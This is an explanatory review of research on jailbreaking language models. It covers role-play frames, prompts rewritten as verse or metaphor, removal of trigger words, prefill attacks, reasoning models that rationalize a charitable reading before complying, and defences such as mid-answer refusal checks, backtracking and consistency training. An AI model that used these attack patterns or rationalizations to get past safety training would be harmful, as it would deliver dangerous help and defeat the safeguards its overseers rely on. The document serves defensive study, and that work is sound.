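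Reasoning also did little for Qwen3 in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments. Inside the frames, its harmful compliance rate on AdvBench was 91.1% with reasoning and 97.4% without it. On HarmBench, it was 87.9% with reasoning and 87.5% without it. By contrast, more reasoning corrected most of GPT-5's misreadings of garden-path sentences like the one about the chef. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, which may explain some of the difference. But rereading helps most when the problem is a misreading. If a model's states already represented the harm on the first reading, rereading the request may only confirm it.

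What a model writes before its answer can still change the answer. In one part of their role-play test, Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined only 10.4% of the concrete questions, but 80.6% when it first had to say, in the same conversation, whether its character knew of the person or thing in question. They suggest that the earlier "No" itself encouraged the refusal, so the gain may come more from the model staying consistent with what it had written than from better recognition. These questions were harmless, and S1-3B's email shows that a written judgement doesn't always stop a model from complying.

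### Settling on a charitable reading

A reasoning model can also notice the harm and then explain it away. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of reasoning traces for testing detectors of harmful behaviour, labels one such step "intent rationalization", in which the model settles on a charitable view of the user's purpose and treats it as a reason to help. Reasoning that considers what the user might want without settling on an answer gets a different label. A separate label, persona adoption, covers reasoning that shifts into the voice of a character or expert who would supply the information.

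Sometimes the model supplies the frame itself. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that justified answering malicious requests by assuming an educational purpose or a fictional setting. Their additional training in reasoning had been harmless.

This behaviour resembles early commitment more closely than any other in this section. The user's purpose is unclear from the request, but the model adopts one interpretation before anything has confirmed it and answers accordingly. As with a garden-path sentence, the first guess is often sensible, because most people who ask about poisons for a novel are in fact writing one.

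But a harmful request may contain no equivalent of "ran" to rule out an innocent purpose. The model then has no contradiction to respond to, and its error is relying too heavily on a guess that it couldn't check. It's also hard to tell from a trace whether the charitable reading led to the answer. *HarmThoughts* describes the step as motivated reasoning, in which the model chooses the interpretation in order to comply, but the same words could come from a mistaken but unbiased guess.

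### What would happen if the play were cancelled?

None of these experiments withdraws a frame after setting it up, so none measures recovery. Chowdhury and colleagues provide two of the three rates in the recovery formula. Averaged over three models, harmful compliance was 13.9% for plain requests and 80.2% inside the complete frame. They did not measure the third rate, which is compliance after a later passage has cancelled the frame.

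There is some reason to expect a late cancellation to work. It can't alter the states of the earlier request, but the tokens where the answer begins come after the cancellation and can draw on it, and editing the states at those tokens restored refusal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues stopped nearly all attacks by placing an example of a refusal at the end of the prompt, and that example would have acted through the same states.

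A cancellation might still cover only part of the frame. A line that ends the story contradicts the scenario but leaves the persona and the output instructions in force. If it worked exactly as well as deleting the scenario, compliance would fall from 80.2% to 50.9%, the rate for prompts with only the other two parts. Recovery would then be

(80.2 − 50.9) / (80.2 − 13.9) = 29.3/66.3 ≈ 0.44.

The true figure could be lower, since corrected material tends to keep more of its influence than deleted material. It could also be higher if the cancellation shows that the story was a pretext, giving the model a new reason to refuse. An experiment that cancelled each part separately could distinguish these possibilities, if it also cancelled harmless role-play and checked that the model still answered the harmless request.

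## Metaphor and verse: when the request itself is disguised

Metaphor and verse change the wording of a harmful request, which a role-play frame can leave intact. Suppose someone asks in rhyme how to rouse an iron horse that has slept in the shed all winter. A model that explains how to charge a motorcycle battery has interpreted the request correctly.

When the hidden request is harmful, a model might work out its meaning while processing the prompt, only while writing the answer, or never. The timing matters because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, according to work by Qi and others cited in *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026). A model that recognised the harm after those tokens would be like a reader who had already acted on the wrong reading before reaching "ran".

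### How often verse works

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each poem once to each of 25 models. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. GPT-5 nano gave none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every poem. The paper calls these poems the "top 20", so the researchers may have picked them because they worked.

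A larger test compares verse with prose. The researchers had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, which raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 8.1% to 43.1%. The increase depended heavily on who had developed the model:

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
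| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%), even though the paper's title calls the attack "universal". All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

The rates probably overstate harmful compliance, because an answer that went along with a harmful request counted as unsafe even if it contained nothing usable. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a likely lower bound, but they also acknowledge that language models tend to overcount harm when they act as judges, which would make the rates too high. The increase from prose to verse is more trustworthy than either rate, since the same judges graded both.

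### Which features of verse matter?

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, examined one model, Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning switched off. They used 2,397 prompts, split almost evenly between prose requests and verse versions of them. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the prose prompts and 46.92% of the verse prompts.

The researchers then took 30 pairs and changed one poetic device at a time, removing it from the poem or adding it to the prose. A single change altered the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme, for example, turned 5 of 30 successful attacks into refusals. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 34%. The researchers also don't report how often an unrelated rewording would have altered the outcome, so rhyme may have had little effect.

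Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. The researchers traced all seven to vocabulary, because they had replaced openly harmful words to make the lines rhyme. Putting such words back into poems and removing them from the prose changed the outcomes, but swapping more neutral words did not. In a few worked examples, adding or cutting figurative language also made no difference. This suggests that vocabulary matters more than metaphor itself, though the researchers give no success rates for the vocabulary test.

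They also looked for a cause in the model's attention. While the model wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer, they recorded how much it attended to six kinds of token in the prompt, such as figurative words, harmful content and punctuation. They averaged these values over four groups of layers and three stretches of the answer, which gives 72 numbers per prompt. A simple classifier using these numbers could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. It predicted whether an answer would be unsafe with only 67.3% accuracy for prose and 65.8% for verse, where always guessing "safe" would have been right 53% of the time.

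Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that verse changes how the model processes a prompt, largely separately from how it detects harm. The evidence is weaker than the classifier's 98.5% score suggests. Attention to punctuation contributed most to that score, and the verse prompts were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, so the classifier may have detected little more than layout. The weak prediction of safety also doesn't show that the model missed the harm. With role-play prompts, researchers found the harm signal in the model's internal states, which this method leaves out.

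### Does the model understand the request?

A model has to work out what a poem means to give the specific help it asks for. A successful attack is therefore evidence against the idea that the model misread the request as harmless from beginning to end. This argument doesn't apply to answers that were judged unsafe only because their tone was cooperative.

A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a model that doesn't understand a poem can look safe. GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1% of the converted verse, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be worse at decoding it. But among OpenAI's open models, the 20-billion-parameter version gave more unsafe answers (23.3%) than the 120-billion one (8.9%). *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a later study of requests hidden in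 stories, found that models that refused rarely identified the hidden content, so they may have refused because the prompt was strange.

Models do well on standard tests of metaphor, partly for reasons unrelated to metaphor. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another, such as whether "Her mind is a steel trap" implies "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant." Replacing the metaphors with literal paraphrases lowered the average score of the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 92.1% to 85.9%, although it should have made the task easier.

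Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute the drop to surface features. Of the five test sets, Qwen did best on the two whose original pairs were most alike in wording, and in all five the paraphrases were longer and less alike. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and some were faulty. In one, "Chanel's muse" became a woman who had worked as a model for the company, which changes the correct answer. Word overlap also can't explain all of the performance, since Qwen scored 90.5% on the set of naturally written sentences, whose pairs were the least alike.

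Fixed associations between words may also help models interpret familiar metaphors but mislead them on new ones. In *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models for 20 literal replacements for a metaphorical word, with and without its sentence. The two lists tended to overlap, which the researchers take as a sign that the models rely on the word more than on its context. Their measure was lenient, though, because a single shared word earned the maximum score.

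### When does the hidden meaning appear?

A model works out the figurative meaning of a short sentence before it begins to answer. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, gave models pairs such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" and asked whether each was literal or metaphorical. They swapped internal states between the two prompts to find which states affected the label. The most influential, apart from those at the differing words and the final token of the prompt, were at the full stop and the word just before it. They did not test metaphors that extend over many lines, as they can in a poem.

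*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the average harm signal in harmful prompts grows steadily from layer 8 to layer 32. Every token of the prompt passes through all those layers before the model writes anything, so the signal can still build in time for the model to refuse.

Some disguises may keep the signal weak. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that effective jailbreaks suppressed it in most of the models studied, whereas the role-play frames left it strong at the request. In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025), language models had low confidence when classifying metaphorical image-generation prompts as sexual or not. Claude Opus 4.5 put the two labels only 6 percentage points apart.

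Chowdhury and colleagues measured the signal of harm in role-play prompts at the request and where the answer begins. The same measurements would be useful for verse. A weak signal at both points would mean that the verse had hidden the harm. If the signal was strong at the request but weak where the answer begins, verse would be working much as role-play does.

### Why doesn't the model refuse?

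Three explanations could account for a model answering a disguised request it understands instead of refusing it. They differ in what should restore the refusal.

| Explanation | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|
| The model revises a harmless first reading too late | Working out the real meaning before answering |
| Safety training never covered such wording | Training on disguised requests |
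| Refusal depends on trigger words | Putting those words back, with the meaning unchanged |

A reasoning model has time to decode a poem before it answers, so if late decoding were the whole problem, reasoning should prevent most of the unsafe answers. In Bisconti and colleagues' larger test, Kimi K2 gave unsafe answers to 64.7% of the verse prompts and its reasoning version to 39.0%. The two versions also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Both gave unsafe answers to 75% of the hand-written poems.

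Better evidence of failed revision comes from outside verse. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compares a statement with two other versions, one that questions it and one that questions it and then reaffirms it. The reaffirmed version endorses the same claim as the original, but in 13 cases chosen for closer study, the model refused only the original. Correcting the internal difference that remained after the reaffirmation restored refusal in 12 of them. So later text can restore a prompt's meaning without restoring the model's response to it, much as the first reading of "the deer" keeps its influence after "ran" rules it out.

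**Gaps in safety training.** In their study of stories, Bisconti and colleagues propose that verse is common in the text models first learn from but rare in the examples that teach them to refuse, though they didn't examine any training data. Other unusual styles also work, as we would expect if the proposal is right. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models on five kinds of literary or scholarly rewriting, none of them verse. The attack success rate rose from 3.84% for direct requests to about 55%.

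Those rewrites also gave the model an interpretation task, so they changed more than the style. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 16.7% of them, compared with over 65% for several other developers' models. So an unfamiliar style doesn't defeat every model, but we can't attribute the difference to training coverage without knowing what each developer trained on.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, removed openly harmful language from the AdvBench requests while trying to preserve their intent. Average attack success across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. But their procedure also moved people and institutions into imaginary settings, which may have worked like a role-play frame.

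Golchin and Wetter also found that many requests in AdvBench are similar to one another. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model can therefore score well on AdvBench by refusing a narrow range of wordings.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of wording better by changing one word of a prompt at a time and testing eight models. When they added an unrelated harmful word to the end of harmful requests that the models had been answering, refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused, replacing one influential word with a synonym reduced refusal rates by 3 to 28 points, while replacing other words changed the rates by at most 2 points.

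Zhang and colleagues found that adding a word that names a literary or playful style reduced Qwen3.5-4B's refusals of harmful requests by about 19 points, compared with adding a neutral word of the same length. Verse may therefore reduce refusals partly through its style, even when it doesn't disguise the request. However, they counted refusals, not harmful compliance, so some of the extra answers may have been harmless.

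Zhang and colleagues added the words with the strongest effect to harmless requests. In 98.6% of the resulting refusals, Qwen3.5-4B treated the added word as part of what the person wanted. The refusals weren't simply keyword matches, because the word had changed the model's reading of the request. Yet in a separate conversation about harmful requests, the same model could often identify an inserted word as one that didn't belong.

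Reliance on trigger words currently has the most direct support as an explanation. A gap in training could account for it, since a model that learns to refuse mostly from openly worded requests may not learn to refuse requests that lack the trigger words.

### Metaphor as a frame

A metaphor can also influence a reader without hiding anything. In 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in a fictional city, which described crime as either a beast or a virus. People who read the beast version were more likely to propose tougher enforcement, and those who read the virus version, social reform.

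In one experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor to the end of the report, and its effect disappeared. They inferred that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret the facts that come after it, which would make the effect a case of early commitment.

Later experiments cast doubt on the effect. In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four experiments that added a version with no metaphor, and in two of them they also asked for people's views before they read the report. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement, and the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments that again found an effect. If the effect is this unreliable when the metaphor comes first, one experiment that found no effect with the metaphor at the end is weak evidence that order matters.

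Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, give an example in which a language model also recommends harsher policies for a problem described as a beast than for one described as a virus. Their experiments, however, concern metaphors in training data. Earlier research found that training a model on bad advice in one subject can make it give bad advice in others. Hu and colleagues suspected that metaphors help bad advice spread in this way because they connect one subject to another.

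After training on 42,700 harmless poems and then on harmful medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave seriously harmful answers to 60.4% of legal questions, compared with 23.8% for a model trained without the poems. The comparison didn't include a model trained on the same amount of ordinary prose, so the extra training may have contributed to the increase. In a smaller model, masking the metaphors in the poems removed only part of the increase.

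In another experiment, they masked the metaphors in the medical advice itself. The resulting model gave seriously harmful answers to 28.8% of security questions, compared with 47.1% when they masked the same number of random tokens. Random masking also covers words like "the", so masking metaphors may have removed more of the harmful advice along with the figurative language. Even if metaphors help bad behaviour spread during training, that is a different process from answering a disguised request, which a model can do without any harmful training.

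## Can models be taught to change course?

A model that complies with a framed or disguised request may be unable to revise its early reading, or may be able to but fail to. Interventions can help distinguish these cases. If a change to the model's software restores refusal without adding any information about the request, the model must already have had what it needed to refuse. Refusal restored by training is weaker evidence, because training may teach the model something new.

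The timing of the change also matters. The model may interpret the prompt better and refuse from the first word, or begin to comply and stop partway through. Much of the research on stopping partway responds to a weakness researchers described in 2024.

### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and others found that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness they called shallow safety alignment. A model without safety training became about as safe as a trained one when its answers were made to begin with a simple refusal. But if a trained model began a harmful answer, for example because an attacker had supplied the first words (a prefill attack), it tended to continue.

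To measure how much safety training changed each position, researchers compare the trained model's next-token probabilities with those of the base model, the version before that training. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_trained(w) · ln( P_trained(w) / P_base(w) ), summed over possible next tokens w

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to comply. The trained model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.1. Then

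D = 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76 nats.

Once a compliant answer is under way, both models may assign a probability of 0.99 to continuing it, in which case D is zero. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a D of about 1.8 at the start of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and about 0.5 later.

Bach and colleagues attribute the decline to a training signal that weakens at later positions. Another, simpler cause may be that most training examples of refusal start with the refusal, so the model gets little practice at stopping halfway through a response.

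They then penalised every token that the base model favoured more than the trained model did. This reduced the success of a four-token prefill attack from 47.5% to 0.2%, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. The penalty contained no information about the request and only exaggerated differences that safety training had already made. However, it raised the divergence to between 6 and 10 throughout the answer, so it did more than restore the model's original caution to later positions.

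### Restarting the answer partway through

Models learn to refuse directly after the formatting tokens that precede their answers. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, insert the same tokens again in the middle of an answer. Their method has three steps:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation so far and adds the formatting tokens to the copy.
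2. The model writes up to 20 tokens there.
3. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

In a second version, a probe classifies the model's internal state at the inserted tokens as harmful or harmless, and the model generates no text.

Without a defence, supplying 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, resisted longer but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. With the inserted tokens, it refused over 95% of the time even after 500. Gemma-2-9B did less well. These are its refusal rates after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, on two sets of requests:

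| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Training on answers that turn into refusals | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Inserted tokens, model writes | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Inserted tokens, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% |

Neither the formatting tokens nor the question about harm adds any information about the request, so the results are good evidence that these models could have refused partway through an answer but usually didn't.

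The harmful answer can, however, make clear what an ambiguous prompt was asking for, much as "ran" settles the deer sentence. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart using one layer's states just after the prompt. As the answer grew, they became easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens but harder at the last ordinary token. A model's own answer may thus contain evidence for revising its early reading that the model doesn't use until something prompts it to decide again.

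In a reasoning model from the DeepSeek family, the probe caught nearly every harmful answer, while the model refused less reliably when it wrote its own continuation. The probe's success is weaker evidence of an unused ability, because a classifier can read information that the model can't use.

The probe's effect on harmless requests is also less clear than it first appears. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probe wrongly stopped only 0.4% of Gemma's answers. But Gemma already refused 14.0% of these requests without any defence, and the probe doesn't undo those refusals.

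For other kinds of jailbreak, the researchers checked every 25 tokens and counted an attack as stopped if any check led to a refusal. By that standard, the probe cut the average success rate against Gemma from over 50% to 2%, but some harmful text may have reached the user first. The method works only where the operator controls the software, and the probe also needs access to the model's internal states. Each check adds about 25 milliseconds.

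Training on answers that turn into refusals was more fragile. It didn't help Gemma against one automated rewording attack, which succeeded 94% of the time with the training and 92% without it. Learning to recover from one kind of bad beginning therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model to recover in general. After only 50 steps of further training on ordinary instructions, the trained model's refusal rate with a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%.

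### Teaching a model to backtrack

Stopping an answer also discards anything useful in it. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, give the example of pages of correct code with one offensive comment. They trained models to name the problem, issue a command to delete the last X tokens, and continue from there.

The software removes those tokens from what the user sees, but the model's states for them remain. The deleted passage could therefore still influence the rest of the answer, as with corrected records.

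Sel and colleagues first trained models on good answers into which they had inserted a harmful passage. They knew exactly how much the model should delete and how the answer should continue. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and another model scores them:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1.0 |
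| Leaves a violation in place | −1.0 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Deletes a violation and continues well | +1.0 |
| Deletes a violation and continues badly | −0.2 |

These rewards determine how certain a model should be before it backtracks. Let p be the probability that a passage is a violation, and suppose the rest of the answer is safe and every correction works. The average rewards are then

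leave the passage: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

delete the passage: p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

Deleting is better once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If every correction failed, the threshold would be 65%. So the rewards encourage a model that corrects itself well to backtrack even when the passage is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. A violation followed by a good correction also earns the same reward as an answer that needed no correction, so the rewards alone give the model no reason to avoid the violation.

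In one test, the attack placed harmful text in the middle of an answer. It succeeded 81% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 61% of the time after reinforcement learning without backtracking. The success rate was 5% after the first stage of backtracking training and 3% after the full method. Across five models, it was 3% to 6% after the first stage and 3% to 7% after the full method, so reinforcement learning added little against this attack. The attack also closely resembles the first-stage training examples, so the low rates tell us less about how the models would handle unfamiliar attacks.

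An earlier backtracking method had made answers noticeably worse, and a judge preferred them to a standard model's answers only 28.2% of the time. With the new training examples, that figure was 49.4%. Because the training teaches the model a new command and how to use it, the success doesn't show that the model could revise beforehand.

### Recovering from unsafe reasoning

A reasoning model can go wrong before it starts its answer. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three such models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. Earlier methods trained a model on other models' mistakes, which may differ from its own.

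A separate safety model checks the reasoning token by token. When it marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the software saves the reasoning up to the first unsafe token. The model being trained later continues from that point several times, without being shown what a recovery should look like. It earns a reward of 1 for a safe final response to a harmful request or a helpful response to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

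The training then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and recovers in one. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets −0.38. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the method skips the group.

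This is better evidence of an existing ability than training on written examples, because the method can only reinforce recoveries the model already makes occasionally. If the model has a 2% chance of recovering on each attempt, a group of eight attempts contains at least one recovery about 15% of the time. Practice on easy cases could still teach the model to recover in cases where it never did before.

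Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that the training made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, especially unfamiliar ones, without making them less helpful or worse at mathematics. They also report that recovery was easier to learn when they cut the reasoning early, before the model had fully committed to the unsafe course. People's answers about garden-path sentences show a similar pattern, in which a misreading is easier to drop if it hasn't lasted long.

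*ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the decision earlier still, by training models to write an assessment and an explicit decision before they answer. The decision determines what follows, and the training changes the model most around that decision and hardly at all afterwards. Safety still depends on a few early tokens, but they now come after an assessment. The method relies on the model to assess the request correctly and to follow its own decision, which S1-3B failed to do with the sexist email.

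### Processing the prompt or writing the answer?

An accidental weakness in some fast models lets researchers separate the two stages. These models skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. Li and Harris (2026) found in *SafeDepth* that one such model, FlexiDepth, gave harmful answers to 41.67% of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak set, compared with 8.33% for the Llama-3-8B model it was built from.

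Li and Harris then made FlexiDepth use all its layers while processing the prompt, while writing the answer, or both:

| Where the model used every layer | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Prompt only | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| Answer only | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

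Most of the safety gain on WildJailbreak came from using every layer to process the prompt, with little from using every layer to write the answer. But using every layer on the prompt also more than doubled refusals of harmless requests, so part of the gain may have come from the model being more cautious in general. The model distinguished harmful from harmless requests best when it used every layer at both stages.

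The prompt stage includes the formatting tokens where the answer begins, and in role-play the refusal signal weakens at those tokens. Restoring the layers could therefore have improved the decision to refuse as well as the interpretation of the request, so we can't conclude that FlexiDepth had failed to understand the prompts.

Other results in the study suggest that the decision matters. A probe at layer 16 of 32 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still had a clear danger signal at layer 20 but led to harmful answers. In a few cases, skipping or restoring a single later layer changed whether the model refused.

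Which layers the model used mattered more than how many. In a smaller test where FlexiDepth gave harmful answers half the time, restoring only layer 18 for the prompt reduced the rate to 21.9%, while restoring only layer 32 had no effect. Skipping layers can also block attacks. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) skipped layers that responded strongly to jailbreaks in a Llama model whose safety training had been disabled. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Because that model had little remaining ability to refuse, skipping the layers probably disrupted the attack itself rather than restoring refusals.

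For models that use all their layers, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a detector that tracks how the harm signal grows across layers at the end of the prompt. On WildJailbreak it scored 98.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, compared with 96.9 for the best separate screening model. This result may not conflict with the finding that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart just after the prompt, because that finding came from a two-dimensional map of the states at one layer, which could easily miss a signal that a trained detector finds across many layers.

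### Separating the request from its frame

The methods so far target the harmful answer or the decision to refuse. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, target the frame. They treat a prompt as a goal combined with a framing, and suggest that the framing changes how much weight a model gives to different considerations:

score = Σ weight(i) × value(i), summed over the considerations i

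The model complies if a weighted sum of the request's helpfulness and harm exceeds a threshold. Suppose a request has a value of 3 for helpfulness and −5 for harm, and the threshold is 0. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 1.2 − 3.0 = −1.8, and the model refuses. If a story shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, and the model complies, although the harm still has a value of −5. This would fit the role-play results, where models still registered the harm. But Farzam and colleagues assume this decision rule and don't measure the weights in a model.

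To find the framing inside a model, they built a set of 6,269 prompts. Many shared a goal but differed in framing, or shared a framing but differed in goal. They then trained a small network to turn the model's internal state into a goal vector and a framing vector, so that prompts with the same goal would have similar goal vectors and prompts with the same framing would have similar framing vectors.

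The separation between goal and framing was only partial. In Llama-3-8B, the framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing vector and the goal for 18%. The goal vector was more distinct, with the goal accounting for 37% of its variation and the framing for 18%. In Llama-2-7B, the two kinds of information were also strongest at different layers.

Their detector, FrameShield, flags a prompt if its framing vector is unusual compared with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts. When the researchers chose the most informative layer for each model, FrameShield classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly across eight models. A rival method scored 59% to 75% on the same prompts.

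Because FrameShield relies on the framing, it may work for new harmful goals. For the same reason, it could flag a harmless story told in an unusual way. It also doesn't lead the model to revise anything. A developer would still have to decide how to handle a flagged prompt, perhaps by removing the frame and having the model answer the plain request.

### Training for the same answer with and without the frame

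Consistency training aims to make a model respond the same way to a request however it is framed. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) gave a model a plain harmful request and recorded its refusal. They then trained it to give the same response when the request came inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play. The training needs no new examples of good behaviour because it uses the model's own refusals as targets.

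They compared this with a second method, which trains the model's internal states instead of its words. It reduces

loss = average of ‖h(framed) − h(plain)‖²

where h is the state of the same token in each prompt, and the average covers all layers and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The plain states come from the model before training.

A test without training suggested why this might work. It used prompts in which a user hinted at a wrong answer, and replaced the model's internal states with those from the same question without the hint. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, then avoided following the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%. The model could evidently answer better once the hint no longer affected how it processed the question.

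For jailbreaks, training on the words worked much better. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that looked harmful:

| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Same internal states | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Same words | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the harmful sets, training on the words reduced attack success from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model substantially less willing to answer the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples of harmless requests would reduce this unwillingness. Some milder training settings caused less of it but also stopped fewer attacks. The tests mixed familiar and new jailbreaks, so the 2.9% doesn't measure how well the model handles a frame unlike any in its training.

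Training a model to give the same response with and without an adversarial frame doesn't necessarily teach it to set the frame aside internally. In experiments with misleading hints, this training made Gemma 3 4B's internal states for the two prompts less alike. The model had apparently learned another way to reach the same answer, perhaps by treating the hint as a warning.

Consistency training also helps only if the model responds well to the plain request. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly, because otherwise they could have trained it to be consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training worsened problems a model already had.

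The training teaches a model that a certain kind of added text shouldn't change its answer, but to revise an early reading, a model has to notice when added text should change it. A model that learned to ignore added text too broadly might also ignore a genuine correction. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and their tests don't include later text that ought to change the answer.

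### Holding a model near its default persona

A persona can also be a direction in a model's internal states. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer the same questions in their usual manner and as 275 characters. They averaged the states for each character, then subtracted the average over all the characters from the default assistant's state. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, points from role-play towards the model's usual behaviour.

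Jailbreaks that assigned the model a persona succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, while the same kinds of question asked plainly drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Pushing the states towards the assistant end reduced the harmful answers. The models usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. For instance, when asked for tactics against polluting businesses, a model suggested boycotts rather than sabotage.

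Pushing every state in this way can affect ordinary answers too, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which acts only when a state moves too far from the assistant end:

new h = h − v · min( h · v − τ, 0 )

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, h · v is the state's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 4, the formula moves a state at 1 to 4 by adding 3v and leaves a state at 6 unchanged.

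Applying the cap to several layers at once reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. A 60% reduction is still far from full recovery, since a model that had complied 80% of the time would comply 32% of the time. But the cap adds no information about the request, so the improvement is good evidence that the persona was suppressing safer behaviour the model could still produce.

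The four tests covered instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None measured how well the model could still play a harmless character, the ability most likely to suffer.

Lu and colleagues also examined whether models get stuck in a persona. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. They conclude that the latest message matters most, which suggests that a clear change of subject could bring a model out of a persona.

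But messages within a conversation tend to be alike, so the latest one also carries information about the earlier ones. Keeping the last message the same while varying the earlier ones would separate their effects. Another of their experiments comes close to this. They gave Qwen3-32B a role and an unrelated question, then followed it with the same set of 440 harmful questions each time. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models they tested. But the role instructions still applied at the second turn, so the experiment doesn't show whether the persona would have persisted if the user had first told the model to stop playing the role.

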